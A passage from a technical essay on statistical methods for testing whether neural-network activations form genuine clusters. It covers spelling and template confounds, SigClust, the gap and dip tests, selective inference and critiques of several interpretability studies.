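| Network | Noun purity | Brand purity | New nouns correct | New brands correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-7B | 0.308 | 0.334 | 0.396 | 0.469 |
| DINOv3-H | 0.269 | 0.351 | 0.365 | 0.427 |
| DINOv3-L | 0.223 | 0.235 | 0.297 | 0.281 |
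| CLIP-B, trained with captions | 0.297 | 0.343 | 0.474 | 0.500 |
| Untrained network | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.146 |
| Chance | 0.164 | 0.162 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The untrained network's purity was significant for brands (p = 0.041) as well as for nouns. This network has not learned what any word means, so some visual property other than length must differ between the categories. According to the paper, the balanced clusters do not rule this out, since a particular suffix or length may still be more common in one category.

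The researchers therefore compared the trained networks with the untrained one. DINOv3-7B exceeded it by 0.125 on nouns, more than five times the standard error of the difference. This is good evidence that the difference reflects more than letter shapes, at least as a random network encodes them. A trained network may detect spelling patterns that a random one misses, so the comparison does not fully rule out spelling as an explanation.

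On new words, the untrained network was no better than chance, with p-values of 0.73 and 0.90. The shuffles for this test stayed within spelling clusters as well as length bands, which may be why the spurious effect disappeared. But the test also used fewer words and a different statistic, which could explain the disappearance instead.

The researchers also recomputed noun purity using only neighbours from the word's own spelling cluster. Each cluster holds 96 nouns, so chance is 15/95, or 0.158. The appendix reports that DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B still exceeded the untrained network, but it gives no figures, so we don't know how much of the effect remained. There are also only four clusters, so words in the same cluster can still differ a lot in spelling.

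Better evidence comes from pairs of words that are related in meaning but not in spelling, such as "germany" and "berlin". In both DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B, 60 per cent of country names had their capital among their ten nearest neighbours out of 1,560 candidates, compared with 1.7 per cent in the untrained network and 0.6 per cent expected by chance. Countries and their capitals share hardly more letters than random words of the same lengths, so spelling is a poor explanation for their closeness.

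Spelling nevertheless has a stronger effect than meaning in these networks. The researchers compared each of 150 words with a synonym and with a word that differs by one letter, such as "torch" with "flashlight" and "touch". The synonym was closer for only 17 words in DINOv3-7B, but for 124 in a text-embedding model. A real effect of meaning can coexist with a much stronger effect of spelling, so a purity of 0.308 was worth testing carefully.

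### Crossing families with templates

All the methods so far try to correct for a correlation between wording and family in existing texts. A researcher who can write new texts can avoid this correlation by using every template for every family.

Suppose there are six families and ten templates, with one text for each combination. If a text's neighbours can't come from its own template, 54 candidates remain, and nine of them belong to its family. The purity expected by chance is 9/54, or 1/6, and the template's shared words can't raise the score. The shuffle reassigns the six family labels within each template, independently of the other templates. But if the same content words fill every template, a text about cats will have the other texts about cats as neighbours. The researcher must then also exclude texts that share its content words, and shuffle labels over the content words.

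Crossing templates with families also makes it safe to subtract each template's average. If a template adds the same vector to all its texts, its average is that vector plus the average of all six families. Subtracting this average removes the template's vector and leaves the differences between families intact. If a template contained only one family, the subtraction would also remove that family's average.

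*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) goes further by varying language, script and wording while keeping the meaning fixed. It uses 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic, with an exact mapping between the two, so the script can be changed on its own. Each sentence also has a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence in the same language, matched in length to within three words. Counting both Serbian scripts, this makes 3,600 texts.

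He recorded which features of a sparse autoencoder were active at the last token in Gemma 3 27B. For two texts, he divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either. The averages over all layers were:

| What changed | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|
| Script only (Serbian) | 0.73 |
| Wording only (English) | 0.63 |
| Language, same script (Serbian and Russian) | 0.50 |
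| Script, language and wording (English and Russian) | 0.39 |
| The same, with an unrelated sentence | 0.13 |

An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share almost no words, so 0.39 against 0.13 is strong evidence that the activations reflect content. Shared digits and names may account for a little of the gap, because an unrelated sentence would usually have different ones. The result is about individual sentences, but the same design could easily test families by finding each English text's nearest neighbours among the Russian texts only and computing family purity from those.

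### Keeping the words and changing the meaning

The opposite design holds the wording fixed. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) studied words with two senses, such as "bank", in three language models. One experiment required sentences in which the word occupied the same position and the tokens lined up exactly, for example "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing".

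They started with 190 pairs of this kind for unrelated senses and ended with 66 to 86, depending on the model. For words with a newer, related sense, such as "mouse", 97 pairs fell to between 25 and 36. Strict matching discards many pairs, but part of this loss came from a further condition, that the model's predictions had to differ clearly between the two sentences. Pairs selected this way can't be used to measure how often a model tells the senses apart, because the selection removes the cases where it doesn't.

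Word order also matters. These models process text from left to right, so the activation at "bank" is the same whether "money" or "fishing" comes later. The clue has to come before "bank", or the test has to use the activation at a later token.

In a separate experiment with less strictly matched sentences, Scott and colleagues found that the two uses of a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again in the late ones, while the predictions diverged most at the end. Measuring purity only in the last layers may therefore underestimate a distinction the model clearly makes.

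### Whether control removes the effect itself

Someone might object that these controls are misguided, because a text expresses its meaning through its wording. A story about grief mentions funerals and mourners because it is about grief. Comparing only stories with the same vocabulary would remove most of what distinguishes the family and guarantee a null result. Karne could not compare texts with the same wording and different meanings, and he notes that no such pair exists. A single ambiguous word can have different meanings, but even then the surrounding words have to differ.

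The objection holds for negative results. The test can't detect a concept that always occurs with its own vocabulary, as with the recipes and contracts, so a researcher who gets a negative result can report only that there is no evidence of clusters beyond wording.

This objection is much weaker against positive results. If purity still exceeds a null that holds vocabulary fixed, as it does for the countries and capitals, the control may have made the effect look smaller but did not create it. How much real signal a control removes also depends on how closely the confound follows the meaning. The spelling of an English noun is a poor guide to whether it names a plant or a device, so balancing spelling in the image study removed little signal. Balancing the vocabulary of grief and joy would remove much more.

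It helps to separate wording that comes from the subject from wording that comes from how the dataset was made, such as templates, instructions, final punctuation and the stock phrases of the model that wrote the stories. Holding the second kind fixed doesn't remove what makes a story about grief. For the subject's own vocabulary, it is usually better to vary the words while keeping the meaning, through paraphrase or translation, than to hold the words fixed. If stories about grief in one language have stories about grief in another as their neighbours, shared vocabulary can't be the reason, and the researcher hasn't had to remove the words that make the stories sad.

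## Testing for separate groups without using labels

Shuffling family labels doesn't move the points, so it can't show whether the activations have gaps. To test for gaps, a researcher can ignore the labels and compare the activations with simulated points that form a single continuous cloud. If the real points are no more clumped than the simulated ones, the comparison gives no evidence of separate groups. The result depends heavily on how the researcher simulates the cloud.

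### What the simulated cloud has to keep

The simulated cloud should have the same spread and the same correlations between coordinates as the activations. Otherwise the test may reject the hypothesis of a single cloud because of the correlations alone.

The reason is that clustering algorithms divide a long, thin cloud more successfully than a round one, even if neither has a gap. A common measure of success is the cluster index. The researcher splits the texts into two groups with k-means, adds up the squared distances from each text to its group's mean, and divides by the same sum measured from the overall mean. A lower index means tighter groups. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, prove that the best split of a large Gaussian cloud has an index of

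$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the variance along the first principal component and the sum is the total variance.

Suppose the activations have 100 coordinates with a variance of 1 each, and every pair of coordinates has a correlation of 0.3. The first principal component then has a variance of $1+99\times0.3$, or 30.7, and the index is 0.80. If we shuffle each column of the activation matrix separately, the correlations disappear, every component has a variance of 1, and the index rises to 0.99. The original activations look strongly clustered by comparison, although their distribution has a single peak and no gap. A comparison with uniform noise drawn independently in each coordinate is misleading in the same way.

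One way to keep the correlations is to build each simulated point from the deviations of the $n$ real texts from their mean:

$$x^*=\bar x+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\,(x_i-\bar x)$$

The $g_i$ are fresh draws from a standard normal distribution. The simulated points are Gaussian with exactly the covariance measured in the texts, and the program doesn't need to store a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

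Shuffling each principal component of the activations separately also preserves the covariance, but it leaves the distribution along each component unchanged. If two groups lie far apart along the first component, the shuffled data will have the same gap, and the test will miss it.

Keeping the covariance may cause the test to miss weak groups. Two groups of equal size whose means are a distance $a$ apart add $a^2/4$ to the variance along the line between them, so real groups also stretch the simulated cloud and make it harder to distinguish from the real data.

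### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the gap statistic to choose the number of groups, including the possibility that there is only one. Let $D_r$ be the sum of the squared distances between all ordered pairs of texts in group $r$, which has $n_r$ texts. The total dispersion within $k$ groups is

$$W_k=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\frac{D_r}{2n_r}$$

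This equals the sum of squared distances from the texts to their group means. It falls as $k$ increases even if there are no groups, so the gap statistic compares it with the dispersion $W_k^*$ in simulated data:

$$\text{Gap}(k)=E\left[\log W_k^*\right]-\log W_k$$

1. Cluster the activations into one group, two groups, three groups and so on, and record $\log W_k$ each time.
2. Draw $B$ datasets from a uniform distribution over a box that spans the range of the data.
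3. Cluster each of them in the same way, and find the mean and standard deviation of $\log W_k^*$.
4. Choose the smallest $k$ for which $\text{Gap}(k)\ge\text{Gap}(k+1)-s_{k+1}$, where $s_k$ is the standard deviation times $\sqrt{1+1/B}$.

Suppose many texts are spread evenly over two clumps, from 0 to 3 and from 10 to 13. Going from one group to two reduces $\log W_k$ by 3.54, and adding a third reduces it by only 0.47. For points spread evenly from 0 to 13, the reductions are 1.39 and 0.81. The gap therefore rises by 2.15 and then falls by 0.34, so the rule selects two groups. For the 300 evenly spaced points in three colours, the reductions nearly match those of the simulated data, so the rule selects one group, even though family purity was 98 per cent.

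The orientation of the box matters because a box along the original coordinates discards the correlations between them. R Documentation's *Gap Statistic for Estimating the Number of Clusters* describes a widely available program that by default aligns the box with the principal components instead. The program also offers several rules for choosing $k$, and these can disagree. For one made-up series of gap values in its examples, the first local maximum is at three groups and the overall maximum is at six. A report that the gap statistic found six groups is therefore hard to interpret unless it also states the box's orientation and the rule used to choose $k$.

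### Why dispersion says little in high dimensions

In *A Graph-based Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters*, Bai and Chu (2024) simulated three Gaussian groups of 100 points with neighbouring centres about 4.5 standard deviations apart. In $d$ dimensions, the expected squared distance is $2d$ between points in the same group and $2d+20$ between points in neighbouring groups. These distances are 4 and 24 in two dimensions, but 1,000 and 1,020 in 500 dimensions. From 50 dimensions upward, the distances within and between groups had almost the same distribution, and the plot of the dispersion $W_k$ had no clear bend at three groups. Clustering into three groups still placed more than 95 per cent of the points correctly, so the lack of a bend is weak evidence against groups.

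The gap statistic can also fail to settle on a number of groups. Mohajer, Englmeier and Schmid (2011), in *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function*, simulated one widely scattered group and one group in which all coordinates but the first were zero. The rule found both groups in two dimensions, but in 100 dimensions the gap kept rising with every added group. When distances within the scattered group are nearly equal, each split lowers $W_k$ by about the same amount in the tested data and the simulated reference data. $W_k$ is smaller in the tested data, so the same reduction lowers its logarithm more and the gap grows. Activations could easily have this shape if one family of inputs comes from a rigid template and another from varied prose.

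The gap statistic can also miss groups of very unequal size. In an example from Mohajer and colleagues with two Gaussian groups five standard deviations apart, it found both only when the larger group had less than about six times as many points as the smaller. *On perfect clustering of high dimension, low sample size data* (2016) tested several methods on simulations with many coordinates and few samples, and reports that the gap statistic performed poorly in all but two of the examples in its main comparison. The reference data for the gap statistic came from a box aligned with the original coordinates, so the choice of null may explain part of the failure.

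### SigClust

SigClust, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008 for data with few samples and many coordinates, defines a single group as a sample from one Gaussian distribution. Huang and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Split the activations into two groups and compute the cluster index.
2. Estimate the variance $\hat\lambda_j$ along each principal component.
3. Draw $n$ points from a Gaussian with these variances, split them with the same algorithm, and compute their index.
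4. Repeat step 3 many times, for example 1,000.
5. Take as the p-value the share of simulated indices that are at least as low as the real one.

Rotating or moving the whole cloud doesn't change the index, so the simulation needs only the components' variances, not their directions. Each simulated dataset also goes through k-means, so the comparison accounts for the algorithm's search for the best split.

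Step 2 is the difficult one because, with 100 texts and 1,000 coordinates, at most 99 components have any measured variance. The original method estimates a background noise level from the data and raises every smaller variance to that level. Huang and colleagues tested this method on samples from a single Gaussian with a variance of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 999. In all 100 simulated datasets, it wrongly rejected the hypothesis that the data came from a single Gaussian.

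The formula for the index shows why. The true variances add up to 1,999, and the best split has an index of 0.68. The measured variances add up to about the same total, but raising the 901 empty components to 1 increases that total to about 2,900. The simulated clouds then have an index of about 0.78, so the real cloud looks clustered by comparison. This matters for language models because a few directions often account for much of the variance in their activations.

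Another estimate subtracts a constant from the large variances so that the total stays correct. With this estimate, the test instead failed on the opposite kind of cloud, giving 70 false rejections out of 100 when the largest variance was only 10. Huang and colleagues recommend simulating with both estimates and keeping the lower index each time. This gave one false rejection for the first cloud and none for the second, but it is often too cautious, so it may miss weak groups.

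Huang and colleagues also applied SigClust to 348 breast cancer samples with 4,000 gene measurements each. The p-value for separating the luminal A and luminal B subtypes was 1. They interpret the two subtypes as parts of one stretched Gaussian with an important clinical division inside it. A category can therefore be very important even if there is no gap at its boundary, and the same could be true of emotions or topics in a language model.

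Some of the other pairs had p-values below $10^{-10}$, which are too small to get by counting how many of 1,000 simulated indices are as extreme as the observed one. *Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* (2014) explains that SigClust can instead fit a normal curve to the simulated indices and read the p-value from its tail. The exact size of such a p-value depends on the curve's shape far beyond any simulated value.

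### The dip test

Hartigan and Hartigan's dip test, from 1985, looks for more than one peak in a list of single numbers. Let $F(x)$ be the share of the texts at or below $x$. The dip is the largest vertical distance between $F$ and the closest distribution with a single peak:

$$\text{dip}=\min_{U}\;\max_x\;|F(x)-U(x)|$$

Here $U$ ranges over all distributions with one peak. The cumulative distribution function of such a distribution gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. To obtain a p-value, the program computes the dips of many uniform samples of the same size and takes the fraction that are at least as large as the observed dip.

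For two equal, evenly filled clumps of width $w$ with a gap of $g$ between them, the dip works out at

$$\frac{g}{4(g+w)}$$

For clumps from 0 to 3 and from 10 to 13, the dip is $7/40$, or 0.175. It is zero when the clumps touch and approaches its maximum of 0.25 as the gap widens. The dip can miss overlapping groups. An equal mixture of two Gaussians with the same standard deviation has only one peak unless their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

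Activations have thousands of coordinates, so the researcher must choose a line and project the texts onto it. A random line nearly always hides the groups. In 4,096 dimensions, projecting onto a random line typically shrinks the distance between two group means by a factor of about 64, so groups 10 standard deviations apart would be about 0.16 standard deviations apart on the line.

Projecting the texts onto a line chosen to separate the groups biases the dip test towards finding two peaks. When there are fewer texts than coordinates, then for any split of the texts into halves, there is almost always a direction along which one half projects to a single point and the other half to another. The dip statistic then has its maximum value, whatever the data. A line through the two k-means centres has a milder form of the same bias. The first principal component is safer because it is chosen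 only to maximise spread, and a Gaussian cloud looks roughly Gaussian along it. But it misses groups that differ only in other directions.

### Curved and heavy-tailed clouds

SigClust can reject its null hypothesis of a single Gaussian when the data form one non-Gaussian cloud with no separate groups. The table compares the cluster index of four such clouds with that of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance. The values for the first three clouds and those in the Gaussian column are large-sample values.

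| Cloud | Index | Gaussian index |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly filled line | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Evenly filled disc | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Ring | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 100 texts and one outlier | 0.20 | 0.49 |

All four split better than the Gaussian, so SigClust would reject the hypothesis of a single group given enough texts. Huang and colleagues report the same outcome for simulated discs and warn that heavy-tailed distributions may not count as one cluster either. They recommend running diagnostics alongside the test.

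In the last row, 100 texts lie at distance 1 from the centre in different directions, and one lies at distance 20. K-means puts the outlier in a group of its own, which removes most of the dispersion. The first token's huge activation dominates the average in a very short text, so a single such text could have this effect under a mean read-out that includes the first token.

The dip test tolerates heavy tails because it allows any distribution with one peak, but it can fail on curved clouds. If points lie evenly around a ring or half-ring, projecting them onto a line can put many of them near its two ends, and the test then detects two peaks in a continuous cloud. The gap statistic is also unreliable on rings. It keeps growing as clusters are added, because cutting a ring into more arcs lowers the dispersion faster than cutting a filled box into more patches.

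A less restrictive null would help. *Universal inference meets random projections* (2021) tests whether the data have a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upward. Gaussian and exponential distributions meet this condition, as does a uniform distribution over a filled disc. A ring does not, and neither does a cloud with tails heavier than exponential, so rejecting this null would still leave a curved or heavy-tailed cloud as a possible explanation.

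### Testing groups on the data that produced them

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not the data contain any. Testing those groups on the same data is circular.

Suppose 100 texts come from a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and we split them at their mean. The means of the two halves are about 1.6 apart. A test that treats the groups as fixed beforehand uses a standard error of 0.2, so the difference is eight standard errors and the p-value is about $10^{-15}$. Family purity with five neighbours is about 0.98, compared with 0.49 for random labels, because only the texts close to the cut have neighbours on the other side. Shuffling the labels 1,000 times would almost certainly give the lowest possible p-value, 1/1001, although there is only one group.

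An informal 2026 analysis of the model Gemma 3 27B used this kind of shuffle test. It represented 64 prompts describing changes in a person's state of mind by the sparse-autoencoder features active at layer 40. K-means split the prompts into groups of 8 and 56, with a silhouette score of 0.80. None of 1,000 label shuffles came close to that score, and this result was presented as confirmation that the structure was genuine. But the test shuffled labels that k-means had itself assigned, so the p-value would have been just as small if k-means had split a single cloud of points in two.

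The silhouette score of 0.80 is better evidence than the p-value. It is higher than the score of about 0.63 from cutting an evenly filled line in half, but the cloud of 100 texts with one outlier would score about 0.92. Layer 40 also had the highest score of the four layers examined, so a fairer test would have clustered simulated clouds at all four layers and kept the best score each time. In the ordinary activations of five other models, the scores were only 0.10 to 0.23. The autoencoder may have created the gap, since it sets weak features to exactly zero, which can turn a gradual difference into an abrupt one.

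The analysis also tested directly for gaps by linking each of 207 prompts to its eight nearest neighbours and comparing the shortest path along the links between two prompts with the straight-line distance. The ratio of path length to straight-line distance was 1 for two pairs within a cluster and between 2.7 and 3 for three pairs in different clusters. The higher ratios were taken as evidence of empty regions between clusters. However, points in a single high-dimensional cloud can all be about equally far apart, which makes a path of three links about three times as long as the direct line. Such a cloud could therefore give the same ratios.

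Shuffling the labels that an algorithm found is a legitimate way to help choose the number of groups. Bai and Chu link similar points in a graph, count the links within groups, and standardise that count using its mean and variance under such shuffles. They choose the number of groups with the largest standardised count. Standardising makes the counts comparable across different numbers of groups, but the candidates start at two, so the method can't return a single group.

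### Selective inference

Gao, Bien and Witten correct the p-value for the fact that the algorithm chose the groups. If $A$ and $B$ are the two groups, their method calculates

$$P\bigl(\|\bar x_A-\bar x_B\|\ge\text{observed distance}\;\big|\;\text{the algorithm returns } A \text{ and } B\bigr)$$

on the assumption that the two groups have the same true mean. It holds everything else about the data fixed, moves the groups together or apart along the line through their means, and works out at which distances the algorithm would still return them. It then compares the observed distance only with those.

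For the 100 texts split at their mean, moving the groups slightly closer pushes a text near the cut to the other side, which changes the clustering. This typically happens once the means are about 0.025 closer, so the observed distance of 1.6 is almost the smallest that could have produced these groups. Given that the distance is at least 1.575, the probability that it is 1.6 or more is about 0.37, so the distance is no longer evidence for two groups.

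The calculation assumes Gaussian noise with a known covariance. The simplest version also assumes that the noise has the same variance in every direction, which is far from true of activations. Gao, Bien and Witten devised the method for hierarchical clustering, and other algorithms need their own calculation of the allowed distances. A small p-value is evidence only that the groups' means differ, which can happen without a sparse region between the groups.

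### Fresh texts

Fresh texts help only if the researcher doesn't repeat the circular step on them. Suppose someone finds the cut in one half of the texts, groups the other half by which side of the cut they fall on, and tests the difference between the groups. The means will again be about 1.6 apart, because position determined the groups in the second half too.

Tibshirani and Walther (2005), in *Cluster Validation by Prediction Strength*, instead test whether the grouping itself recurs. They cluster the two halves separately, then assign each text in the second half to the nearest centre from the first. For each group $j$ found in the second half, they calculate the share of its pairs of texts that the first half's centres also place together. The prediction strength is the lowest of these shares:

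$$ps(k)=\min_{j}\frac{\text{pairs in group } j \text{ placed together}}{\text{all pairs in group } j}$$

They choose the largest number of groups for which the prediction strength stays above 0.8 or 0.9. They applied hierarchical clustering to data from 85 breast cancer patients, in which an earlier study had described at least four classes. The prediction strengths for two, three and four groups were 0.53, 0.42 and 0.34, and they concluded that none of these clusterings was significant. With k-means, one of the classes appeared well separated from the others.

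A high prediction strength is weaker evidence of gaps. If a Gaussian cloud is so elongated that it is nearly a line, k-means will cut it near the middle in both halves of the data. With 1,000 texts in each half, about 5 per cent of a group would typically lie between the two cuts, giving a prediction strength of $0.95^2+0.05^2$, or about 0.9, without any gap. To look for a gap, the researcher can choose a direction using the first half and run the dip test on the second half along it.

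Researchers can also write new texts intended to fall inside the supposed gap, such as stories halfway between grief and joy. If the activations of these texts fill the gap, it came from the choice of texts. The groups are more credible if the activations stay on one side or the other, as they did when Gupta and colleagues added clock times to weekdays.

### Simulating the whole pipeline

The most general remedy is to run simulated single clouds through everything that happened to the real activations. For a study that clusters a map, the steps are:

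1. Estimate the mean and covariance of the activations, using corrected variances if there are fewer texts than coordinates.
2. Draw $n$ points from a Gaussian with that mean and covariance.
3. Apply the same rescaling, PCA and UMAP settings.
4. Run the same clustering algorithm, including the choice of the number of groups, and record the same score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and compute the p-value as for a label shuffle, counting the simulated scores at least as good as the real one.

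*Statistical Significance for Hierarchical Clustering* compares the clustering of real data with the clustering of data simulated from a fitted Gaussian. One example uses 1,000 datasets simulated from a Gaussian fitted to 96 observations. Running UMAP on each simulated dataset before clustering extends the test to the map, which takes more computing time but no new theory. If UMAP creates gaps in Gaussian data, the simulated maps will have them too, so the real map is evidence of separate groups only if its separation is stronger than theirs.

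The test still only compares the data with a Gaussian. To allow for heavy tails, one can rescale each simulated point so that its distance from the mean matches that of a randomly chosen real text, then repeat the test. If texts share templates, the simulation should include this shared structure too, for example by drawing one random position per template and adding a smaller random deviation for each of its texts.

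*Mapping LLM attractor states* shows why the simulation should include the dimensionality reduction. The post's author gave the model DeepSeek v3 the 1,000 longest conversations from a public dataset and, after each one, asked it to describe the part of itself that felt "most alive". A separate OpenAI model turned the answers into vectors, and UMAP reduced these to 50 dimensions. Four methods for choosing the number of clusters all gave five, which the author took as tentative evidence of real clusters, or "attractors" towards which the model's responses tend.

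All four methods used the same UMAP output. If UMAP had split a continuous cloud into five pieces, all four could have found those five, so their agreement is weak evidence of clusters in the original vectors. Fifty dimensions are less restrictive than two, but UMAP could still split a cloud this way. The post reports no comparison with simulated data that has no clusters. A better check would repeatedly run a single Gaussian cloud through the same steps and count how often all four methods agree on a number of clusters.

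The author could also predict an answer's cluster from the conversation that preceded it, with an average kappa of 0.505 on conversations not used for fitting (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This is good evidence that the answers depend on the conversations, but it doesn't show that the clusters are separate. If similar conversations led to similar answers, the five pieces of a continuous cloud would also be predictable. About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, which the author thinks explains the "sensual" cluster, and another cluster consisted of answers in languages other than English. One reader suggested asking a very different question to see whether the same clusters return, which would test whether they depend on the question's wording. The vectors describe the text of the answers, so even five real clusters would not establish that DeepSeek's activations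 form groups.

### Coherent clusters without gaps

People often judge clusters by reading examples from them, and a language model can do this at scale. An informal analysis of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used k-means to divide token activations from layer 20 into 64 clusters, then split these repeatedly until there were 2,048. In each of 500 trials, a language model received two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters. The language model identified the real cluster about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the features of a sparse autoencoder.

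This is strong evidence that activations near a cluster's centre come from recognisably similar contexts, but not that there are gaps between clusters, because nearby points in a continuous cloud are also similar. Suppose texts varied smoothly from casual to formal and we cut that range into 64 pieces. The 20 snippets nearest the middle of a piece would be almost equally formal, so a judge could easily tell them from 20 snippets taken from across the range.

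The choice of examples also made the task easier for clusters than for autoencoder features. At the 64-cluster level, the 20 snippets were those closest to the cluster's centre out of roughly 161,000 candidates. An autoencoder feature had only about 39 candidates on average, so its 20 snippets included many weak examples. The analysis gives this as a possible reason for the difference in scores.

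The judge may also have relied on repeated words. Each snippet had a mark on the token whose activation had put the snippet in the cluster. Osman and colleagues found that a word's nearest neighbours in early and middle layers are mostly other occurrences of the same word. A judge could easily recognise a set in which the same token is marked 20 times, even if the snippets had no broader category in common.

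A useful control would give the judge the same task with snippets from the 20 nearest neighbours of a random activation. If accuracy were again about 97 per cent, the clusters would have added nothing beyond local similarity. Accuracy barely changed between 64 and 2,048 clusters, as one would expect if the judge were mainly detecting that similarity.

The analysis also replaced a token's activation with one pointing towards a cluster's centre. In the two printed examples, the model then produced text that would normally follow a token typical of that cluster. This suggests that the model's output depends on where the activation lies. Testing the boundaries would require moving the activation in small steps from one centre to another and checking whether the output changes abruptly at the boundary and changes less over equally long paths within a cluster.
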